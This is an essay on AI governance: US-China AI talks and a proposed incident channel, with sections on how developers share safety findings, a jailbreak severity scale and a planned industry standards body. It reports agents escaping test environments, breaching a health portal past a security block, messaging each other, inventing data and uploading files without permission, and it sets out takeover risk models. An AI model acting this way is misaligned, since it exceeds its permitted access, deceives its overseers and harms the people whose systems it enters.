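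Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI after they met in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance. In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently, according to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The nuclear commitment was easy to make because neither government had said it wanted a machine to make that decision.

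Formal talks then lapsed. A round planned for September 2026, twenty months into Donald Trump's second term, would be the first under his administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which cites Reuters.

The presidents had made that round possible when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said they had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, as South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had asked whether the summit could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. The agreement to hold a dialogue was still procedural, but later that month Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects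 for cooperation "promising".

The September round took place within the two countries' trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trade negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, which helps the work on safety, but they also bargain over tariffs and chips, and a dispute about either could delay that work.

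### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own list of what the presidents had agreed.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
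| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both countries agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American wording from a White House fact sheet. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) give most of the Chinese version.

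The accounts conflict only on terminology. The White House announced that both countries would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for "applicable technologies", according to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. Mint reported that a ministry spokesperson said China attached importance to the American position and that all parties could discuss the matter and "seek consensus". This wording implies that consensus had not yet been reached, so China had probably not agreed to change its own usage.

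The disagreement could do harm because the two governments may not mean the same technology. "Super intelligence" also has an older, much narrower meaning, and the White House did not explain which technologies were "applicable". A government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could therefore argue that the system involved was too ordinary to count.

The two accounts share a larger gap. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

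### What happened in November

Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already running by early October. Bessent's later remarks suggest that this was premature. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides had agreed to establish such a channel. He expected the presidents' next meeting to advance the dialogue and the countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

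Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". He also opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

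The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the Lima statement, in which the two countries promised human control only over the use of nuclear weapons and otherwise called for prudence in military AI. However, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the meeting mentions this agreement.

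Bessent also described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" at one point and only "major" actions or operations at another. Choosing a single target or judging a piece of intelligence might fall under the first description but not the second. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

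Having a human in the process may not be enough either. CCTV retold a CNN story about an American patrol that prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying nuclear material. Although humans were involved at every stage, no one caught the error until just before the operation, when an officer took a second look and found that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo.

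Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal safeguards were a good thing. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece.

The presidents discussed AI in November, as planned. But reports of their meeting mention no separate session between officials and no exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, without giving details, and that the United States was slower to publish its own account.

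### How an incident channel would work

A government can warn another only about incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

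Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold based on access gives earlier warning than one based on harm, but it produces more notices, many of which could be trivial. Notices based on harm may arrive too late to prevent anything.

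Each side also needs someone on duty. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators, which makes sense because the first useful conversation would be about network addresses and log files. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would escalate the most dangerous cases so that both leaders quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

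The notice would have to be specific enough for the other side to act on. It could give the time of entry, the machines and accounts involved, what the agent copied or changed, and whether its developer had shut it down. The other government would confirm receipt, warn the victim, check the details and report back. It might also agree not to retaliate while it checked.

### An agent in a foreign hospital

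Suppose an American company is testing an agent that collects medical data. The agent escapes its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It copies so many records that the booking system fails, and ambulances have to take patients elsewhere.

Without a channel between the two governments, Chinese investigators would see only a skilled intrusion into critical infrastructure from American addresses. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shortly before the Shenzhen summit. He thought it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

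Suppose a channel exists and the company's monitoring system detects the escape that evening. The company stops the agent and calls the American contact office, which has to decide whether the incident passes the threshold. It passes Triolo's test because the agent entered the network without permission. The office may not know whether it passes Chan's test, because the company can see its agent's commands but not the diverted ambulances. A threshold based on harm depends on information that only the victim has, which is a good reason to set the threshold at unauthorized access, at least for hospitals and other critical services.

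The American office sends its notice, and its Chinese counterpart alerts the hospital. Engineers there disconnect the affected machines and compare the notice with their own logs. They also look for any program the agent left behind, which the company could not see from California. If the logs match the notice and the activity has stopped, it is easier to believe that the incident was an accident.

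The software flaw that the agent used would be hard to disclose. The hospital in Chengdu needs to know what the flaw is to repair it, but American hospitals may have the same flaw, and a Chinese intelligence agency could exploit it before they repair theirs. The two offices might agree to inform the software's maker first, but the Chengdu hospital would stay exposed while it waited.

A notice does not prove innocence, since an attacker could send a false one. Some invented numbers show how much it might help. Suppose Chinese officials start out thinking that an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect the United States to report 80% of its accidents, and to disguise 20% of its attacks as accidents. If a notice arrives, the chance of an attack falls from 50% to 20%:

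(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

If no notice arrives, the chance rises to 80%. Silence becomes a reason for suspicion, which is dangerous if the company hasn't noticed what its agent did.

If American companies detect escapes so slowly that the government can report only 30% of accidents in time, a notice lowers the chance that an incident was an attack only to 40%, and silence raises it only to 53%. Chinese officials then learn very little from the channel, however honest the people running it are. Its value depends heavily on how well companies monitor their own systems.

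### Where the channel would fail

One case suggests that monitoring is the weakest part. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data bypassed a security block and entered a government health data portal. It obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed only in August, during a review, and told Australia by email on 10 September, according to CCTV. A direct line between the two governments would not have helped in the meantime, because nobody who could have used it knew about the intrusion.

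The channel also depends on someone being responsible for the agent, but the agent could be an open-weight model that someone is running on rented computers in a third country. The model's developer may never learn that it has entered a hospital's computer systems, and both governments may be unaware of who started it.

Sisson separates deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour in research. Attacks are even harder to address, and the channel suits accidents much better. No government is likely to report its own spying, and a victim that suspects an attack has a reason to keep its findings secret. The channel would also do little about Bessent's complaint in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

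Concerns about secrecy could weaken the channel even if both sides began in good faith. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. Every notice gives a rival information about a company's models, its security failures and what its monitors can detect. If either government used that information for spying or publicity, the other would probably send fewer notices.

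In a crisis, one government may not answer the other's call. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Regular contact between technical staff might survive a crisis better than a phone line that only ministers use, but nobody has yet tested this for AI.

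### What the Cold War hotline teaches

Officials and journalists often compare the planned channel with the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has described discussions of a practical, basic mechanism of this kind. Despite its name, the original was an encrypted telegraph link. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement for it in June 1963 and began using it that August, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders exchanged messages.

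The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The two governments agreed on very little else, but they built it within months because both feared an accidental war. Its written format also suits an AI incident, because translators can check a message and engineers can copy addresses and times from it exactly.

The hotline comparison is weaker on the main difficulty, which is that leaders may not know what their own country's AI systems have done. Kennedy and Khrushchev each knew roughly what they had ordered their own forces to do, so each could tell the other something useful. A president whose country's AI agent has broken into a foreign hospital's network may first hear about it from the victim. The hotline also connected two leaders with clear control over their weapons, whereas several private companies and many users run powerful AI models.

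The hotline did not slow the arms race, which continued for decades. A working AI channel could likewise make a race less likely to cause a war without making developers more careful.

### Keeping a lead or seeking mutual restraint

The American administration wants the talks to reduce misunderstandings while the United States stays ahead. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

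Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, the United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still sees dialogue as a way to build confidence and help each government understand the risks. Chan adds that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. He considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

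In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue instead that each state should prefer mutual restraint to racing, and that the main obstacle is trust. They start from a belief held by many supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a state that expects to lose has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it finishes. They argue that winning would also be dangerous, because a system powerful enough to overwhelm a rival could escape its makers' control, especially if they built it in a hurry, and whoever did control it might no longer answer to voters or courts.

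How much danger does this argument need? Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 8 to a state and that winning safely is worth 10. Racing ends in war or loss of control with probability r, which is worth 0. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 10(1 − r), so restraint is better only if

10(1 − r) < 8

or r is greater than 0.2. At r = 0.1, racing is worth 9, and a state would race even if it trusted its rival completely. At r = 0.4, racing is worth 6. With the other payoffs from the earlier stag hunt, the state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will too.

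Much of the dispute is therefore about r, which nobody can measure. In remarks that CCTV broadcast, Geoffrey Hinton compared the situation with the 1950s, when the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate against nuclear war because neither wanted one. He said that no country wants AI to take over either. This shared interest helps only if leaders think a takeover is reasonably likely. Trump's view of the technology as "almost completely good" implies a low r.

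Even if r is high, supporters of a lead can reasonably reply that restraint is foolish if the rival secretly carries on, and that neither government can yet check on the other well enough to rule that out. The model by Armstrong and colleagues also supports their case in one respect, since a team that is further ahead can take more precautions without being overtaken. But in that model a single decision-maker holds the lead. American companies are only a few months apart, so a company that used the country's lead over China to do more safety work could lose its place to another American company. The national lead would improve safety only if the companies slowed down together or the government made them do so.

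Talks are worth having because they could raise trust towards the level at which restraint makes sense. Even if trust never reaches that level, they could prevent some accidents from turning into conflicts. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests that the two countries begin by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. That could later lead to technical topics that researchers in both countries might study together.

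### Chinese views and the effect of chip controls

Chinese leaders present their country as the more willing partner. Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control fits this, as does China's support for stronger regulation at the UN. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times, a state newspaper, that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. State media rarely print experts who contradict their government, so such comments are better evidence of China's official position than of the range of opinion among Chinese specialists.

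Some Chinese commentators are more suspicious of American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had sought the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also expected tighter controls on Chinese AI, which they believed would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

On 16 November, three days before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. The rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a research institute in Beijing, said the United States needed to take concrete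 steps to address the problems it had created.

Export controls on chips are central to the American plan for keeping a lead. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the most advanced China can buy under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while trying to build their own supply, and were probably many years behind. If he is right about the gap, the controls may still slow China considerably. But the low orders also fit the Chinese prediction of self-sufficiency. If China no longer wants American chips, the United States will have less to offer or withhold in later negotiations.

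The controls make trust harder to build because they and the safety talks can look like parts of one policy. A Chinese official who has just lost access to rented chips may reasonably wonder whether an American proposal on testing or limits is another way to hold China back. An American official can answer that the controls are necessary because there is no reliable way to know what China would do with the chips. Each country's precautions then give the other a reason for distrust. Inspections of chips and data centres might eventually reduce this distrust, but they would require more openness than either government has offered.

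The controls have not stopped the talks so far. Trump and Xi met as planned despite the new rules, and China's welcome was unusually warm. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks that Beijing sees Trump as its best hope of preventing further restrictions and that divisions within his administration are driving the latest ones. China may therefore have continued the talks partly to protect its access to chips, which is a less stable motive than a shared fear of accidents.

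AI remains one of the hardest subjects in talks between the two countries. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with easier subjects could build trust. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

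## Sharing safety research, tests and incident reports between rival developers

Developers can exchange safety findings without waiting for their governments to reach an agreement. A company that discovers a fault in its model can warn rivals whose models may have it too, and can share the test that revealed it. The company often loses little competitive advantage by doing so, since few customers choose a model because it is less likely than its rivals to break into other people's servers. But the files that describe a fault often contain trade secrets, and attackers may be able to use them to exploit the fault.

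### Four strategies for easier cooperation

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies that each work by changing some of their five factors: trust, shared upside, exposure, advantage and shared downside.

| Strategy | Factors it improves | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Correct false beliefs | All five | Companies learn that their interests conflict less than they thought and that others share their worries |
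| Collaborate on shared problems | All five | Common solutions make care cheaper, and joint work shows who is doing what |
| Open development to oversight | All except shared upside | A company can show that it is careful and see whether others are |
| Reward high standards | All five | Praise, money, law or access to chips favours careful companies |

The table lists almost every strategy as improving almost every factor, so it gives a company little help in deciding where to begin. The paper's explanations of how each strategy works are more useful.

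One false belief is that developers can ignore safety and security risks without harm. Another is that rivals' interests are more opposed than they are. A company that thinks only about its position relative to others will see no point in a safety method that helps everyone equally, even if the method removes a danger that could ruin them all.

Joint research can make care cheaper. In the stag hunt described earlier, mutual care is worth 8, exploiting a careful rival 6, mutual carelessness 3 and taking care alone 0, so a company takes care if it thinks the chance that its rival will is above 0.6. Suppose that a shared monitoring tool saves a careful company 1, whatever its rival does. Taking care then pays when

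9p + 1(1 − p) > 6p + 3(1 − p)

or when p is above 0.4. But suppose the tool also contains a trick for faster training, which a careless company can use to get further ahead of a careful one. If that raises the reward for exploitation from 6 to 8, the condition becomes

9p + 1(1 − p) > 8p + 3(1 − p)

and p must be above two thirds. The companies now need more trust than they did before they shared anything.

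Askell and colleagues suggest joint work on benchmarks, safety datasets, formal proofs about what a system can do, and defences against faked media. In 2019 they found little explicit collaboration of this kind between companies or across borders, although researchers learned much from one another's published papers. Managers sometimes did not want to publish early or at all, and code and results were hard to separate from product plans.

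Rival developers can share findings more safely in small steps. Suppose two companies each hold findings the other wants, and either would lose 6 units by giving all of its findings away for nothing. A company that gets nothing back loses all 6 units if they exchange everything at once, but only 0.5 if they exchange a twelfth each month and it stops after the first. The company that cheats also gains less, because it receives one instalment and forgoes the rest. This works best when the exchange has no fixed end, because neither company has a reason to send its last instalment if both know it is the last.

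Rewards for careful companies could include early access to the newest chips. That might motivate them more than praise, because they need computing power to compete. But a chip designer such as Nvidia would have to make some paying customers wait, and it would need an accepted standard for deciding which ones.

### What makes a finding safe to share

A finding is safest to share if the answer to each of these questions is no:

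- Would it help the recipient build a more capable model?
- Would it reveal the sender's trade secrets or plans?
- Would it help someone attack a model, or use one to do harm?

Few findings pass on every count. The following ratings are rough, and individual cases will differ.

| Finding | Raises capability | Reveals secrets | Helps attackers | A sensible way to share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method | Slightly | Rarely | Rarely | Publish the method but keep some questions private |
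| Interpretability method | Possibly | Rarely | Rarely | Publish the method but not every result |
| Jailbreak report | No | Rarely | Yes, until repaired | Tell the affected developers first |
| Incident report | Rarely | Often | Yes, until repaired | Give a general warning at once and the details later |
| Training technique | Often | Often | Sometimes | Decide case by case |

Evaluation methods are the easiest to share because a developer can run a rival's test on its own model without learning anything about the rival's model. But a test for dangerous biological knowledge may have to contain some of that knowledge. Questions that become public can end up in training data, and models may then score well without the ability the test was meant to measure. A developer can also use a test of hacking skill to train its model to hack better.

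Interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, might reveal something that the model's answers hide. A company can use a published method on its own model and keep the results private. But this work also carries a risk, because engineers who understand why a model makes mistakes may be able to make it more capable.

A jailbreak is a way of getting around a model's safeguards, often by disguising a forbidden request. Telling the affected developers about a jailbreak first, as software companies do with security flaws, gives them time to fix it before attackers learn of it. This protects open-weight models much less, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

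Training techniques are the hardest to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to produce answers like the ones they prefer, came partly from safety research. It also helped turn language models into popular products. A company that shares such a technique makes its rivals' models better behaved and easier to sell.

Whether a developer should share a finding depends partly on who would receive it and when. The maker of a flawed program needs to know about the flaw, but a public notice might help thieves. Trade secrets lose value as rivals catch up, so a company may be able to publish in six months what it could not publish today.

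Some parts of an incident report are easier to share than others, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. In late May, OpenAI could have told other developers that its agents were passing messages to one another. Engineers elsewhere would then have known what to look for, and the disclosure would have revealed no obvious trade secret and hardly helped an attacker. The security flaws that the agents later used needed more care, because other companies might have been running the same software. The full transcripts were even harder to share, because they could reveal how OpenAI builds and tests its models.

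However, the leaders who could have authorised such a warning did not know how significant the messages were. Companies may therefore have to improve their internal reporting before they can report better to their rivals.

The public directory planned at Macron's November meeting relies on a similar distinction, since it would leave out sensitive evaluation results. Libnanews reports that the evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control. If developers decide which of their own results are sensitive, they will be tempted to classify embarrassing ones as sensitive too.

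### Testing one another's models

A developer can also let a rival test its models directly for faults. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025. In September 2026 they were negotiating a legally binding agreement for further tests, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, which relays a report by The Information. Each company would have access to the other's commercial models through an API, which lets software send requests to a model and receive its answers. Neither would keep the data it obtained.

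A rival has a strong motive to test a developer's model thoroughly, because it gains from finding faults the developer missed. It is likely to find more of them if it uses different methods. In an invented example, a model has 100 serious faults and its developer finds 70. A rival using its own methods might find half of the remaining 30, leaving 15. If both companies used the same standard tests, the rival might find only 5 more, leaving 25. Requiring every developer to run identical tests would make results comparable, but the developers would be more likely to miss the same faults.

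A rival testing the commercial models would not have found the danger that led to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models involved were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their cyber risks. The rival would not have seen those settings or the weak points of the sealed environment. Cross-testing is better suited to problems that customers could encounter, such as a model that gives dangerous advice or takes actions nobody requested.

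Some newer techniques may make outside testing harder. Mint mentions recurrent depth, in which a model processes a question repeatedly before it answers. This can make the model more capable but harder to monitor. A tester who sees only the final answer may have little idea how the model reached it.

The promise not to keep data would discourage each company from using its rival's answers to train its own models. But if nobody keeps the transcripts, an outsider cannot settle a disagreement about what a model did, and researchers cannot re-examine the same behaviour with a better method. The tested company or an independent evaluator could avoid this by keeping a copy.

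### The Frontier Model Forum's scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to cooperate on the safety of advanced models. The Forum has an information-sharing agreement, but a company that receives a warning also needs to know how urgent it is. Many developers and evaluators use their own ratings, so two companies may rate the same jailbreak differently. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a common scale that the Forum has drafted for jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks.

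| Component, rated from 0 to 3 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do |
| Capability scope | How many different kinds of attack it helps with |
| Ease of deployment | How easily someone can use it |
| Ease of discovery | How easily someone else can find it |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The four scores produce an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits the effect of the other scores. For example, criminals can already pay someone to flood a website with traffic until it fails, so a jailbreak that only helps them do this gets a zero for capability gain, however easy it is to use. A jailbreak gets a 3 if it makes the model about as useful for cyberattacks as a version without safeguards.

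The scale could make sharing safer. A company could immediately tell its rivals that it had found a critical jailbreak that enabled several kinds of attack, but withhold the exact wording until they were ready to fix the problem. Researchers outside the companies could use the same ratings to argue that a developer was responding too slowly.

One weakness is that the baseline for capability gain moves. As other tools improve, the same jailbreak adds less to what attackers can already do. This makes sense for a developer deciding what to repair first, but a careless company can lower everyone's ratings by releasing a powerful hacking model with weak safeguards. OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals has a similar effect. Ratings could therefore fall because the world had become more dangerous.

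The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. The Forum may not remain the only group for exchanging such findings. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Separate exchanges could together cover more developers, but only if they pass urgent warnings to each other.

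### Why companies may report too few incidents

Reporting an incident takes staff time, embarrasses the company and may lead to lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose that six developers each have one serious incident a year, and that a company loses 3 units by reporting its incident while each of the other five gains 1. If all six report, each loses 3 and gains 5, a net gain of 2. But a company that stays silent while the others report loses nothing and still gains 5. All six have the same reason to stay silent, and if they all do, none of them gains anything.

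The developers could share reports only with companies that submit their own. A company that withheld its reports would then lose 5 and save 3, so reporting would be worthwhile. A company could still get around the rule by claiming that it has had no incidents, so the others would need an independent way to check, such as embedded evaluators. It would also help to reduce the harm that reporting does to a company, for example by keeping its name confidential.

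Companies sometimes report their failures voluntarily. OpenAI has disclosed that, during training, an agent tried to retrieve historical data with an exposed access key and invented the data when this failed. Another agent uploaded files to the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. These reports are useful to rivals because they describe behaviour that other models might share, and they reveal little about how OpenAI's models work. But readers cannot tell how many similar cases a company has left out.

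Sam Altman has supported a formal process for disclosing significant incidents to the government, according to Mint. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for a law that would require frontier developers operating there to report incidents rapidly, enforced by a regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) links the plan to a review of the OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

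The government accepted the review's 18 recommendations, including one to explore protections that would encourage companies to report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The announcement of the law did not include limits on how authorities could use what companies disclosed. These limits matter because a company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it has a reason to say as little as the law allows. But protection would go too far if it let a careless company avoid responsibility simply by reporting the harm it had caused.

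### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies had been in contact for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

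Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a joint AI safety body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms.

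Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays The Information's account that the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. In that account, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*.

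The working group wants SAFA to do the following:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

A body that specified what earlier promises require would fill a gap, because nobody has the authority to interpret the Seoul commitments. Certifying auditors could also be useful, because a developer that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

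The group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has enough resources to test increasingly complex models. More testing could help, as long as the two bodies don't just duplicate each other's tests or let developers choose the more lenient examiner.

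It is also unclear which developers would have to meet the standards. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, though SAFA could include them later if their models exceeded a capability threshold. SAFA would set that threshold itself, so a group led by three companies would decide which of their competitors needed assessment.

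Candidates for senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. His OpenAI role shows how hard it is to find people who understand frontier models but have no ties to their developers. The working group had not formally approached some candidates, and others may have dropped out.

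Most of these details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and Stan notes that The Next Web, which published the article, had not verified them. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December.

Signatories of the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord does not name any auditors or say in detail what they must test. Developers may therefore hire auditors before SAFA exists to certify them, and these first contracts could become the model for later ones even if they are poor.

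### Self-regulation in other industries

Askell and colleagues compare two American attempts at industry self-regulation. The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident. Chemical companies commit themselves to higher standards through a programme called Responsible Care. Observers generally consider INPO more successful. The table also includes FINRA and the current plan for SAFA.

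| Body | Industry | Government power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Nuclear power | An agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and provide sanctions |
| Responsible Care | Chemicals | No comparable agreement |
| FINRA | Brokerage | Supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| SAFA, as planned | Frontier AI | None |

Askell and colleagues think the regulator may explain the difference between the nuclear and chemical programmes. Citing King and Lenox's (2000) study of Responsible Care, they suggest that self-regulation may need meaningful sanctions to work. Without sanctions, a company can benefit from the reputation of membership while leaving expensive improvements to other companies, which then have less reason to pay for them.

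The comparison does not prove that sanctions made the difference, because the industries differ in other ways. American electricity companies mostly served separate territories when they founded INPO, so a company that helped another rarely lost customers to it. The electricity companies also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every nuclear plant. Chemical companies make many different products and often compete directly.

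As with the nuclear operators, a disaster at one AI developer would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But AI developers compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, so a body that worked well for companies with separate markets might be weaker in AI, even with the same powers.

SAFA's model is FINRA, which can fine or expel brokerage firms. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can overrule its decisions. SAFA's founders want to copy FINRA's self-governance without a public authority above it. Stan writes that they had not set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

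A penalty must be large enough to matter even when breaches are hard to detect. Suppose that careful companies earn 8 each, while one that secretly exploits a careful rival earns 10. If SAFA detects a quarter of breaches and imposes a fine F, the expected fine is F/4. Exploiting a rival that is certain to be careful stops paying only when

10 − F/4 < 8

or when F is above 8. The fine would have to exceed everything a careful company earns in the example. If SAFA detected four fifths of breaches, a fine of just over 2.5 would be enough. Better monitoring can therefore replace a large part of the punishment, which matters for a private body that may struggle to collect heavy fines from its own founders.

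Expulsion could work as a penalty if membership were valuable, for example if governments bought AI only from certified developers or insurers charged uncertified ones more. Membership would then affect sales even if no law required developers to join. If customers ignored certification, an expelled company would lose little and would no longer have to follow the rules.

Voting rules also affect how strict the standards are. If three members would accept standards costing up to 2, 5 and 8, a rule that all must agree would probably lead them to settle on 2, the most that the least willing member accepts. A majority could choose 5, but the company that wanted 2 might leave. Independent directors could push for more, but they would face the same threat. A members' body can therefore raise standards most easily where its members already want to be careful and mainly fear that others won't be.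 Such a body may be enough in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The charge of self-dealing

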